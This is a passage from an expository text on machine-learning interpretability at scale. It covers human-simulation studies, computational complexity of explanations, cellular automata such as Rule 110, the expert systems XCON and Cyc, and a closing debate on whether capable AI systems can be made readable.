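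A profile takes longer to write than a single label and requires access to the model's components. A single label with a stated criterion is enough for a model of one kind, such as a five-input linear formula. But "grey" alone gives very little information about a mixed model. If a form has room for only a few words, "readable classifier, opaque part detector" is much more useful.

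## Measuring how fast simple models become unreadable as they grow

A decision tree with three tests on every path has 2³ = 8 leaves, and most people could read all of it in a minute. With 20 tests on every path, as in the earlier example, a tree has 1,048,576 leaves, but one decision takes only 20 tests. If 500 such trees vote, one decision takes 10,000 tests.

Suppose a clerk needs two seconds per test. Working through one decision in the deep tree then takes 40 seconds, while reading every test in that tree takes 24 days without a break. Working through one decision by the 500 trees takes about five and a half hours, although no single step is harder than in the single tree.

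Size here means the number of tests, weights or inputs in a model, regardless of the computing power used to train it. As size grows, local interpretability (of one decision) and global interpretability (of the whole model) change at different rates.

| Model | Steps for one decision | Steps in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 3 | 3 tests | 7 tests |
| Full tree, depth 20 | 20 tests | 1,048,575 tests |
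| 500 full trees, depth 20 | 10,000 tests | 524,287,500 tests |
| Linear model, 20 inputs | 20 multiplications | 20 multiplications |
| Linear model, 5,000 inputs | 5,000 multiplications | 5,000 multiplications |
| Neural network, 20 inputs, two middle layers of 100 units | 12,100 multiplications | 12,100 multiplications |

Doubling the depth of a full decision tree doubles the work of following one decision but squares the number of leaves. Linear models and ordinary neural networks use all their weights for every input, so following even one decision means going through the whole model.

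Trees learned from data are rarely full. Each leaf needs at least one training example, so a tree trained on 4,000 people has at most 4,000 leaves. Researchers also cap the depth to keep trees readable. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) caps depth at six, following earlier work on compact trees. That cap allows at most 63 tests and 64 leaves.

Small trees can be much less accurate, though. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) gives the example of predicting household income from a survey of 4,000 people. One readable tree explained 28% of the variation in income among people outside the training data. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth six explained 55%, but writing it out takes 500 × 64 = 32,000 rules.

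### Working out a model's output by hand

Step counts don't show how many steps people get right. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) measured people's accuracy with 1,000 participants recruited online. Each participant worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units, and then the new output after a small change to one input. The tree was a flow chart, and the other two models were worksheets with a blank for each product and sum. The inputs had no meaning, so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. The table covers the 930 participants who passed a check of basic addition and said they had really tried.

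| Model | Correct output | Correct output after the change | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

If everyone who couldn't work out the first answer guessed, only about 54% of participants simulated the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. These are poor results for models with at most five inputs. Many participants evidently could not finish the sums, even though a linear model of that size easily passes Lipton's test in theory. The worksheet may have contributed to the difficulty by making participants put their total into a formula with an exponent. That step was unnecessary, because the output is "yes" exactly when the total is zero or more.

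Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a program performs for each input. A tree takes three operations per test and two at the leaf, so a path of five tests takes 17 operations and a path of ten takes 32. Participants took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the count rose. The logistic regressions and networks covered narrower ranges of counts that didn't overlap with each other, so it is hard to tell whether the networks were difficult because of their size or because they were networks.

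Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with more than 100 operations. Following a path of 20 tests through a tree takes 62 operations, which is within that limit if the limit applies to trees. A vote by 500 such trees takes 31,000 operations.

### New concepts, longer rules and repeated terms

Two models with the same number of steps may not be equally easy to read. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules about the food preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Participants had to choose a suitable food or drug, check a recommendation against the rules, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. The analysis included 367 of the 900 people recruited and excluded the rest, mainly for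 failing the practice questions.

An extra concept, a combination of conditions that readers had to evaluate as a unit, added about six seconds to the time needed for a correct answer. An extra line added about one second, and an extra term in the rules' conclusions added about two. The effect of length passed the strict threshold for significance in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same conditions in more lines had no significant effect in either setting.

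Lage and colleagues also compared naming a concept and defining it once with spelling out the combination it stood for wherever it occurred. Readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer with the named concepts. This is surprising, since splitting up a long argument usually makes it easier to follow. Perhaps readers lost time looking up the definitions. A model made shorter by defining new terms may therefore not be quicker to read.

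None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so the difficulty probably showed up as extra time, and the practice questions had already removed the people who found the task hardest. The longest rule sets had only ten lines, plus definitions in some cases, so the results don't show that a reader could get through 10,000 lines at one second per line.

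### Visible weights and overlooked errors

People often want a readable model so that they can catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments, with 3,800 people in total, to test whether readability helps. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or didn't. All versions gave the same predictions for the ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

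In the first experiment, people who saw a model with two visible weights were best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw eight weights were the worst of the four groups, behind even people who saw no weights. Neither a smaller model nor visible weights made people follow the model's good predictions more closely, although on average they would have done better by adopting those predictions unchanged.

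To test whether people caught errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, so it valued this apartment far too highly. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, it came back for participants who saw the model from the start, unless they were also warned that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. This explanation fits all four experiments, but other causes are still possible.

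The participants were laypeople who used one linear model to price a dozen or so apartments, and an estate agent might have done better. The researchers designed the trap by reading the model's weights, which would have been much harder with an opaque model. Visible weights seem to help someone with time to examine the model, but they can hinder someone who is trying to price apartments.

### Rules against weights in newer experiments

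The advantage of trees in the 2019 experiment does not hold in general. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. Participants were given a decision tree, a set of linear weights, or a random mixture of the two as an explanation. They could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

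On the mushroom data, people who could see a tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see weights. On the wine data, seeing a tree gave no such advantage, and people working from memory did better with weights (72.3%) than with a tree (63.9%). Working from memory made readers of trees much less accurate but made little difference to readers of weights. The mushroom data had more non-linear patterns, which suit a tree, and the mushroom tree was slightly smaller than the wine tree.

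Within the tested range, model size made no significant difference to how easy the models were to read. Trees of depth three were about as easy as trees of depth two, and models with six weights were about as easy as models with three. This is some reassurance for anyone adding a few terms to a small model, but it is little evidence about a tree of depth 20.

Rawshan and colleagues also interviewed 24 students as they worked. Some ignored inputs with small effects, and others skipped the multiplication and judged by the sign of each weight and whether the input looked high or low. An operation count therefore overstates how much calculation many readers do, and their shortcuts are least reliable when the total is close to the threshold. The explanations approximated the network and agreed with it in 90% of the cases shown, so even a reader who applied them perfectly would have made some mistakes.

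Predicting a model's output is also different from knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants predicted an AI's decisions about time series and then described what drove those decisions. Only 14 of the 51 people who had seen fully correct explanations described the rule correctly. Some of the others may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words. An assessor looking for evidence of understanding should probably test whether people can both predict the output and describe the rule.

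An overgrown model can be simplified. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reduced equations for financial decisions step by step to scorecards and simple tallies. The 36 people surveyed thought the simpler versions were easier. But a simplified rule could classify cases well without reproducing the original equation's decisions. A bank that publishes the tally but decides with the equation is then giving its customers a post-hoc explanation.

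### Smallest reasons and smallest changes

All these readers had to work through the models themselves. A refused applicant might be content to let a computer do that and report which facts settled the decision, or what would reverse it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model by how hard it is for a program to answer such questions.

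Suppose a bank gives 3 points for an income of at least 30,000, 2 points for no missed payments and 1 point for savings, and lends to anyone with 3 points or more. An applicant who meets all three conditions has 6 points and gets the loan.

The smallest set of inputs that guarantees this answer contains only the income, which is worth 3 points whatever the other two inputs are. The payments and savings together are also worth 3 points, but neither is enough alone. Both sets are correct explanations, and a program that drops one input at a time until it can drop no more, like the one Izza and colleagues used on tree paths, may end with either. If it tries to drop income first, it succeeds and must then keep the other two, so it ends with the larger set.

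At least two inputs must change to reverse the decision. Losing the income leaves 3 points, which is still enough, but losing both the income and the savings leaves only 2. Barceló and colleagues also consider how many combinations of the unknown inputs lead to a positive decision. If the bank knows only that the applicant missed no payments, the other two inputs have four possible combinations, and three of them lead to a loan.

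A program can find the smallest guaranteeing set by trying every possible set and, for each one, every combination of values for the inputs outside it. With three inputs, this takes 3³ = 27 checks. With 20 inputs it takes about 3.5 billion, and with 100 inputs about 5 × 10⁴⁷, too many for any computer to finish.

For a points system, the program can take a shortcut by sorting the inputs by how much each contributes to the decision and keeping the largest until the answer is certain. Here it keeps only the income. This works because the points for each input don't depend on the other inputs, so a computer can easily handle a linear model with 5,000 inputs.

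### Complexity classes and the three kinds of model

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. The class P (also written PTIME) contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube.

NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time. "Can changing at most three inputs flip this network's answer?" is in NP, because a program can check a proposed set of changes by running the network on them. coNP contains the problems for which a proof of "no" can be checked that quickly. "Do these inputs guarantee the network's answer?" is in coNP, because a single counterexample proves that they don't.

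The class Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the program could also get instant answers to NP questions. For a neural network, "Is there a set of at most five inputs that guarantees the output?" is in this class, because a program would have to find such a set and also confirm that no combination of the other inputs changes the output. Finally, #P is the class of counting problems, such as how many combinations of inputs lead to a loan.

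A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists assume that no program can solve every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and that problems complete for Σ₂ᵖ are harder still. The results below depend on both assumptions.

Barceló and colleagues studied three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and no path through it tests the same input twice. A perceptron is a linear model with a threshold, like the points system. A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary neural network.

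| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a change to at most k inputs flip the answer? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do at most k inputs guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set guarantee the answer? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions of a partial input give "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

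Networks are the hardest of the three, or tied for hardest, on every question. This matches the usual opinion that trees and linear models are more interpretable. Neither of those two is more interpretable than the other overall.

Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest guaranteeing set is hard not only for diagrams but even for single decision trees. The bank's rule shows why. As a tree, it grants the loan if the income is high. Otherwise it checks payments and then savings, and refuses the loan if either check fails. To guarantee a loan, the chosen inputs must block the path to every refusal. Fixing the income blocks the paths to both refusals, while fixing the payments blocks only the first and fixing the savings blocks only the second.

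A program can easily check whether a given set of inputs blocks the refusal leaves by going through them one by one. But no known fast method always finds the smallest set of inputs that together block thousands of leaves.

These classes don't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use a finer scale. If the levels of that scale are distinct, as researchers assume, then finding the smallest change to the input that flips the network's answer is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. This result, which applies to networks whose weights don't have too many digits, is one of the few proofs that greater depth by itself makes a network harder to explain.

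### Adding more trees, or letting inputs interact

Checking whether a set of inputs guarantees the answer is easy for a single decision tree but hard for an ensemble of trees that vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that this check is coNP-complete for tree ensembles and that finding a smallest such set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, the same complexity classes as for neural networks. Limiting each tree to a small fixed size doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from combining the votes.

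Limiting the number of trees helps, because a program can answer most of the questions in polynomial time when that number is fixed. The known methods take roughly mᵏ steps, where m is the number of leaves per tree and k is the number of trees. Three trees with 1,024 leaves each have 3,072 leaves, as do 384 trees with eight leaves each, but mᵏ is about a billion for the three deep trees and a 347-digit number for the 384 shallow ones. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend fewer, deeper trees to anyone who wants to compute explanations.

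Linear models lose their advantage much sooner. Checking a guarantee is coNP-complete for an ensemble of only two. One model can accept applicants with at least 100 points and the other those with at most 100, so an applicant passes both only with exactly 100. Finding inputs that add up to an exact total is a well-known hard problem. An ensemble of neural networks, by contrast, is no harder to check than a single network, because it can be rewritten as one larger network.

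Interactions between inputs have a similar effect. A neural additive model gives each input its own small network and adds up the outputs. For such a model, the number of queries needed to find a smallest guaranteeing set grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. Each query goes to a verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each small network may take a few inputs instead of one, the problem is again as hard as for networks in general.

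They illustrate the difficulty with three inputs that are each 0 or 1. One small network takes x₁ and x₂, another takes x₂ and x₃, and the answer is "yes" if the sum of their outputs is at least zero. With x₁ and x₃ both fixed at 1, the first network outputs −2 if x₂ is 0 and 3 if x₂ is 1, while the second outputs 3 if x₂ is 0 and −2 if x₂ is 1. The sum is 1 either way, so fixing x₁ and x₃ at 1 guarantees a "yes". A program that adds the worst case of each network separately gets −4 and misses this guarantee. To find it, the program has to consider the two networks together, and in a large model a chain of shared inputs can connect nearly all the networks.

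If the interactions form small separate groups, the program can treat each group as a unit, and the problem becomes manageable again. Refaeli and colleagues tried this on nine datasets. On German credit records, their method needed an average of 31% of the inputs to guarantee the answer, compared with 66% when inputs were dropped one at a time, and it took less than four minutes per case instead of 51. On a housing dataset, however, it was about five times slower than the simpler method. When they let up to four inputs interact, the search became much harder to finish. These guarantees cover only inputs close to the original one, so they are weaker than the guarantee in the points example.

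### Hard in the worst case

A hardness proof shows that every fast method fails on some models of a given type, but a bank's model may not be one of them. The proofs use artificial models that encode difficult puzzles, and training may rarely produce anything similar. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a better theory would identify what makes a class of models hard to interpret in practice.

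Counting completions for a linear model is #P-complete, but only because the weights may have very many digits. Suppose a points system has 100 yes-or-no inputs worth up to 20 points each. The total can't exceed 2,000 points, so a program can go through the inputs one at a time and tally how many combinations produce each total. This takes about 200,000 additions, while checking every combination separately would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks. Even with long weights, a program can quickly compute a close approximation.

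Logic and optimisation solvers also find guaranteed explanations for some tree ensembles, despite proofs that this can be computationally hard. For a particular model, the times Refaeli and colleagues measured are more informative than its complexity class. But times measured on small tables of data don't show how long explanations would take with thousands of inputs, so an assessor who expects a model to grow should repeat the measurement at several sizes.

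The classes also don't measure how hard it is to explain a model of one fixed size. A network with three yes-or-no inputs belongs to the hardest type in the table, but a program can find its smallest guaranteeing set in 27 checks.

### Where people and computers disagree

People and computers differ most on large linear models. A computer can quickly find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision by a model with 5,000 weights, while people had trouble with eight visible weights in the apartment experiment. But that set could contain 2,000 inputs, which may be too many for a person to make sense of.

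The complexity results and the experiments with people also differ on which questions are difficult. Computing an output is trivial for a program, whether the model is a tree or a network, so the complexity table omits that task. But Slack and colleagues saw many people fail at it. Finding a change that flips the answer is in P for both trees and linear models, but people found it harder than predicting the output. In the wine experiment of Rawshan and colleagues, participants found such a change in 43.6% of cases with weights and 26.8% with a tree. Some of those failures were due to the mismatch between the explanation and the network.

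The two measures agree better on ensembles. If every path in the three deep trees described above has ten tests, a decision takes 30 tests, compared with 1,152 for the 384 shallow trees. A person who wants to follow one decision should therefore prefer the deep trees too, although any single shallow tree is easier to read in full.

A program can make up for some of a reader's limits by picking out the inputs that are enough to determine a prediction. For the 40-test path in the thyroid tree mentioned earlier, a doctor can easily read the five or six inputs it picks out, but has to either trust the program that the others don't matter or check its result. A second program can do this check quickly for a tree by going through the leaves, but the check may be too slow to finish for a large neural network.

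## Checking whether understandable parts make an understandable whole

Someone with enough time to read every part of a large model might still not understand the model. A programmer can learn how a transistor switches a current, how transistors make up a processor, how a compiler turns Python into instructions for that processor, and how to write and train a neural network in Python. The programmer then understands every kind of part in the system and how the parts connect, but still doesn't know how the trained network distinguishes a wolf from a husky. Interpretability is therefore not composable, meaning that a system of understandable parts connected in an understandable way may not be understandable itself. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the same situation as a paradox.

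Any plan to explain a network piece by piece faces the problem of combining the explanations. If ten thousand researchers each explain one circuit, someone still has to put the ten thousand explanations together, and the smaller the pieces, the more of the difficulty lies in that step. Similarly, an inspector could check every logic gate in a computer and find that each works correctly while the computer runs a program that steals passwords.

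Yet engineers build huge systems that people can manage. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code. People can manage it because programmers limit how the parts connect. Someone who calls a function to sort a list has to know what it returns but not how it works, so a thousand lines of code may add only one fact to remember. Ordinary training doesn't limit a neural network in this way, and any unit in one layer can affect any unit in the next.

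Even so, nobody understands the Linux kernel well enough to rule out serious faults, and security flaws can go unnoticed in it for years. People also have a high-level description of neural networks, that training adjusts their weights to reduce errors, but it is too vague for most purposes. The argument shows only that understanding the parts doesn't guarantee understanding the whole, which may still be possible. Anyone who calls a large system white-box because its parts are understandable still needs a description of the whole that can be used to answer the questions people will ask.

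### Rule 110 and the Game of Life

People might struggle to understand the kernel or a neural network simply because they read slowly. Some cellular automata are a stronger example, because mathematicians have proved that no general method can answer certain questions about them.

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, each cell changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. In Rule 110, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1. All other cells stay the same. A single 1 in a row of 0s grows to the left:

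| Step | Cells from the first 1 to the last |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 3 | 1101 |
| 4 | 11111 |
| 5 | 110001 |

Anyone can check these rows by hand and trace each cell back to the start. But *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) gives a procedure for translating any Turing machine, a simplified computer with unlimited memory, into a starting row for Rule 110. The sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the machine halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a given machine will halt, so none can determine whether the sequence will appear.

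Neary and Woods showed that Rule 110 can simulate a Turing machine with only a polynomial slowdown. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) also uses this result. A fast way to predict Rule 110 would therefore speed up other long computations too, so such a method is unlikely to exist. Researchers originally assumed that the slowdown was exponential. In that case, a million steps of Rule 110 might have covered only about 20 steps of the Turing machine, and skipping them would have saved very little computing.

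The same kind of limit applies to the Game of Life. Zwirn (2023) notes in *Explaining Emergence* that no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. But some patterns are easy to predict. A "glider" moves one square diagonally every four steps, and a "glider gun" produces a new glider every 30 steps. A person who knows this can predict where a lone glider will be after 4,000 steps without working through the steps.

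These proofs cover unlimited grids and all possible starting patterns. A row of 100 cells with its ends joined has only 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself. A program could in principle run it until it does, but that could take up to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is far too many in practice. The proofs don't show that any particular starting row is hard to predict.

Stephen Wolfram calls a system "computationally irreducible" if the only way to find its state at step n is to go through all the earlier steps. The grass automaton is not irreducible, at least when it starts from a single shoot, because a formula gives its population at any step. Zwirn points out that Wolfram's definition is too fragile, because a method might go through slightly different steps and still save no time. He therefore calls a function irreducible if every way of computing its nth value has to pass through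 close approximations of all the earlier values. As of Zwirn's paper, nobody had proved that Rule 110 meets this stricter definition. Physicists who call it irreducible usually mean only that some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable.

Rule 110 meets the Kalmykovs' condition of operational transparency, because a person can inspect or change any cell at any step. Their second condition is that the rules come from a theory of the domain. But even if an ecologist derived rules equivalent to Rule 110 from sound axioms about plants, the same questions would still be undecidable. A person who controls the local interactions can trace every event but has no general way to predict the overall result.

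### Asking coarser questions

People rarely need to know the state of one cell after a million steps. A physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules, and a similar simplification might work for automata. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld searched for such simplifications in all 256 elementary rules. They published their first results in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* and a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*.

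Their method, coarse-graining, divides the row into blocks of N cells and gives each block a single new value, with some different blocks sharing the same value. They then look for a rule that works on the new values alone. For every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then simplifying the row must give exactly the same result as simplifying first and running the new rule for one step. This condition is much like the one for causal abstraction, with time steps in place of interventions.

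Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours read 001, 100 or 111, and the resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were 1. Every three steps, the black blocks follow one step of Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are black too. This is because three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row, which need seven, which need nine. So if ten adjacent blocks are black and the blocks on either side are not, we can predict that eight will be left after three steps of Rule 146, six after six steps, and none after 15, without following the random-looking cells in between.

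Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which a car moves right if the next cell is empty. The coarse automaton divides the road into pairs of cells and records whether each pair holds zero, one or two cars. It shows stretches of empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams. These categories are meaningful to a traffic engineer, although they leave out which of the two cells a car is in.

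Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. They found none for Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, or for the versions of these rules that are mirrored or have 0 and 1 swapped, but they suspect a larger search would find some. They also argue, from experiments with thousands of random automata, that almost any automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough, but they could not prove it.

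The figure 240 overstates how many rules become easier to understand, because some of the simplifications are slight or trivial. Grouping Rule 110's cells into blocks of six gives 64 possible blocks, and the simplified version still has 63. Grouping them into blocks of 12 gives 4,096, of which the simplification eliminates 1,131. Rule 110 can also be reduced to an automaton in which everything vanishes after one step, by tracking only the sequence 01010. This correctly predicts something about an undecidable system, but the prediction isn't useful, because Rule 110 never produces that sequence and it can appear only in the starting row.

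They found a better example in an automaton by Albert and Culik that can imitate every other automaton. It has 14 cell states, and some entries in its rule table are optional. If those entries are filled in suitably, a simplified four-state version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them. So even a system that can run any program may be easy to predict in some respects.

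For the Kalmykovs' definition, this means that someone can have either local control or an understanding of the whole without the other. A person who knows only the coarse version of the traffic model can predict its jams but can't trace a single car. With Rule 146, a person could know every cell and might still not notice the shrinking black blocks. The local rule contains all the information needed to find these blocks, but Israeli and Goldenfeld had to search through many possible simplifications to find them.

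### Reading coupling from the rule table

Being able to find such structure directly in the rules would help. *How Local Rules Generate Emergent Structure in Cellular Automata* (Pita, 2026) takes a step towards this by removing irrelevant inputs from each entry in a rule table, much as Izza and colleagues removed redundant tests from decision trees. In Rule 18, for example, a 1 always becomes 0, whatever its neighbours are, so two adjacent 1s change independently of each other.

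Two adjacent cells and their outer neighbours form a window of four cells, which has 16 possible states. Pita calls the two middle cells coupled if both of their new values depend on the same shared cell. Coupling is unavoidable in some states, impossible in others, and in the rest depends on which of two equally simple descriptions one picks. Under Rule 18, coupling is impossible in five states: the four in which both middle cells are 1, and the one in which all four cells are 0. Rule 30 has no states in which coupling is impossible.

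The 256 rules fall into 88 classes if rules that differ only by mirroring or by swapping 0 and 1 count as the same. Pita simulated one rule from each class from 50 random starting rows and measured how often adjacent cells were uncoupled. The number of windows where coupling is impossible predicted this frequency with a Spearman correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the rules identically.

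Part of this agreement is built in, because the measured share is how often those same windows occur in the simulation. If all 16 windows were equally common, the share would be exactly the number of such windows divided by 16. For Rule 18 that would be 31%, compared with the measured 26%. In 31 of the 88 classes, the number is 0 or 16, which fixes the share without any simulation. The correlation shows that windows are common enough to keep the ranking roughly intact, but it is weaker evidence that global behaviour can be read from local rules than 0.89 suggests.

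The result for Rule 18 is more impressive. Its patterns look random, but earlier researchers, working backwards from simulations, had found large regions in which every second cell is 0 and the cells in between can have either value. Pita derived the same pattern from the rule table alone, by checking which simplified entries could follow each other along the row.

This supports the Kalmykovs to some extent, since it shows that explicit local rules can reveal how parts of the whole will be organised. But Rule 110 has no windows where coupling is impossible, so the method finds no independent regions that would make it easier to analyse. Pita also reports that the measure doesn't predict whether a rule's behaviour will be periodic, chaotic or complex. Under a definition of white-box that relies on local rules, we would still have to run a simulation to find out.

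### XCON and Cyc

Automata are artificial test cases. Expert systems are a more practical one, because people wrote their rules in terms that other people could read.

XCON, originally called R1, worked out which components an order for a Digital Equipment Corporation computer needed and how to arrange them. Like MYCIN, it applied if-then rules. It had fewer than 1,000 when Digital began using it in 1980. Bachant and McDermott counted about 3,300 in their 1984 article *R1 Revisited*. In a 1987 paper on XCON's maintainability, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen put the number at 6,200 and reported that about half the rules changed every year, which is roughly 12 changes per working day.

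They judged that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. An engineer could read any one rule, but whether it applied depended on the current data, much of which other rules had produced. Going from 1,000 rules to 6,200 raises the number of pairs that might interact from about 500,000 to about 19 million. Digital responded by rewriting XCON in a new language, RIME, which gave the rules more structure.

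So readable rules were not enough to make the program safe to modify, and the engineers responded by changing how the rules fitted together. Not all of the trouble was due to size, because Digital kept releasing new products and any program that described them would have needed frequent changes.

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is a much larger attempt to write down everyday knowledge by hand. In a 1995 article, Lenat estimated that it had taken a person-century of work and contained about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms. Reading every axiom, at ten seconds each, would take nearly four months without sleep. Its builders divided the knowledge into contexts, and statements had to be consistent only within their own context. For example, the general statement that vampires do not exist does not conflict with a statement in the context for *Dracula* that one does.

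Cyc can list the statements it used to reach an answer, so a person can still follow individual answers even with a million axioms in the system. This is an advantage over a neural network. But nobody can keep that many axioms in mind to predict how a new one will affect the rest, and Cyc never came close to handling the range of text that language models do. Cyc is evidence that hand-written knowledge can stay locally interpretable as it grows, but not that people could write an equally capable replacement for a language model.

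### Whether any capable system would be hard to read

Critics of deep learning sometimes call a language model's weights giant inscrutable matrices and would prefer to build AI out of something else. The opposing view is that any system that predicted text on every subject equally well would be about as hard to read, because it would need to represent the same enormous number of facts, such as that tyres are usually black but look brown when muddy.

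The small loan network showed that matrices can be readable when their weights are picked by hand. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) presents other hand-built networks in which every weight has a known function, but warns that training may leave the neurons reordered, rescaled and entangled. It counts H! possible orderings of H neurons and calls this a fundamental limit on explaining networks after training. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 orderings, but reordering seems fairly harmless, since swapping the loan network's two middle neurons would not make either one harder to understand. Entanglement is a more serious problem because an entangled neuron no longer has one job that a person could name.

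Supporters of matrices add that they are easier to study than brains, the other known route to general intelligence. A researcher can copy a network, stop it at any point and change one number exactly. Researchers have edited a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and have redirected a maze-solving network by changing a single activation. These edits show that people can control parts of a network they only partly understand, but not that anyone could explain all of it.

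Much of the apparent clarity of other methods comes from labels. For example, a causal diagram might show that the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and that either can make the pavement wet. The diagram looks easy to understand because its variables have familiar names, but the calculation doesn't use those names. If someone replaced them with random strings, the diagram would give the same answers, but a reader would have to work out what each variable stood for. If a program learned a diagram with a billion variables, its users would have the same problem, because nobody would have named the variables. Even a named variable might not track what its name suggests.

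The diagram would still have an advantage over a neural network. If researchers discovered that a neural network was using a large causal diagram internally, they would regard this as major progress, even if they couldn't name the variables. People who build the diagram themselves know from the start that their system uses one. They also know which kinds of calculation it can perform, whereas a neural network of the same size could be performing almost any kind.

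A system with fewer parameters is easier to read, but how much that helps depends on the numbers. Suppose a neural network needs a trillion unlabelled parameters for a task and another kind of system needs only a billion. At one parameter per second, a person would need about 32,000 years to examine the first and 32 years to examine the second, so nobody could read either unaided. If the numbers were 5,000 and five, a person could understand the second system but not the first.

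A similar disagreement arises over computer code. One side points out that a short Python program for adding numbers on a clock face is far easier to understand than a network that has learned to do it with trigonometric functions. The other side replies that the program has no unlabelled parameters, so it is weak evidence about tasks that require knowledge of the world. A fairer comparison might be between an image classifier with 100 million weights and five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. The code would probably be somewhat easier to work with, because software can simplify code and prove things about it more easily than it can with weights, but people would still need a very long time to understand it.

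Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who want a different approach don't all expect people to write out every fact by hand, as Cyc's builders tried to. In 2025, AI safety researchers debated what a more readable design could consist of instead. There are too many facts to write down, so the program would have to learn them. But neural networks already have a short, readable learning algorithm, and people still can't read what the networks learn.

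One proposal is to have the algorithm store what it learns in a known format, so that researchers could find one concept among a billion and see how the system uses it. Another is to separate the system's knowledge of the world from its goals and make only the goals readable. The system would then be a grey box, transparent in the part that matters most for safety. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither comes with a method for building a system as capable as today's language models.

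Another argument comes from security engineering. Engineers secure a complex product by restricting how they build it, because checking an arbitrary finished product can be extremely difficult. Even a tiny program can be hard to prove things about. For example, one program takes any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and then repeats. Decades of work have not settled whether every starting number eventually leads to 1. Builders who avoid such calculations don't have to prove anything about them. This seems a better reason to look for alternatives than the size of the matrices, but it depends on finding restrictions that don't also remove the abilities people want.

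*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) uses a comparison with expert systems to argue that no such restriction can succeed completely, because the valuable part of a language model is exactly the part nobody can explain. It cites Wolfram's similar view that forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from the power of irreducible computation, and a 2025 theorem that any explanation much simpler than a model must be wrong for some inputs.

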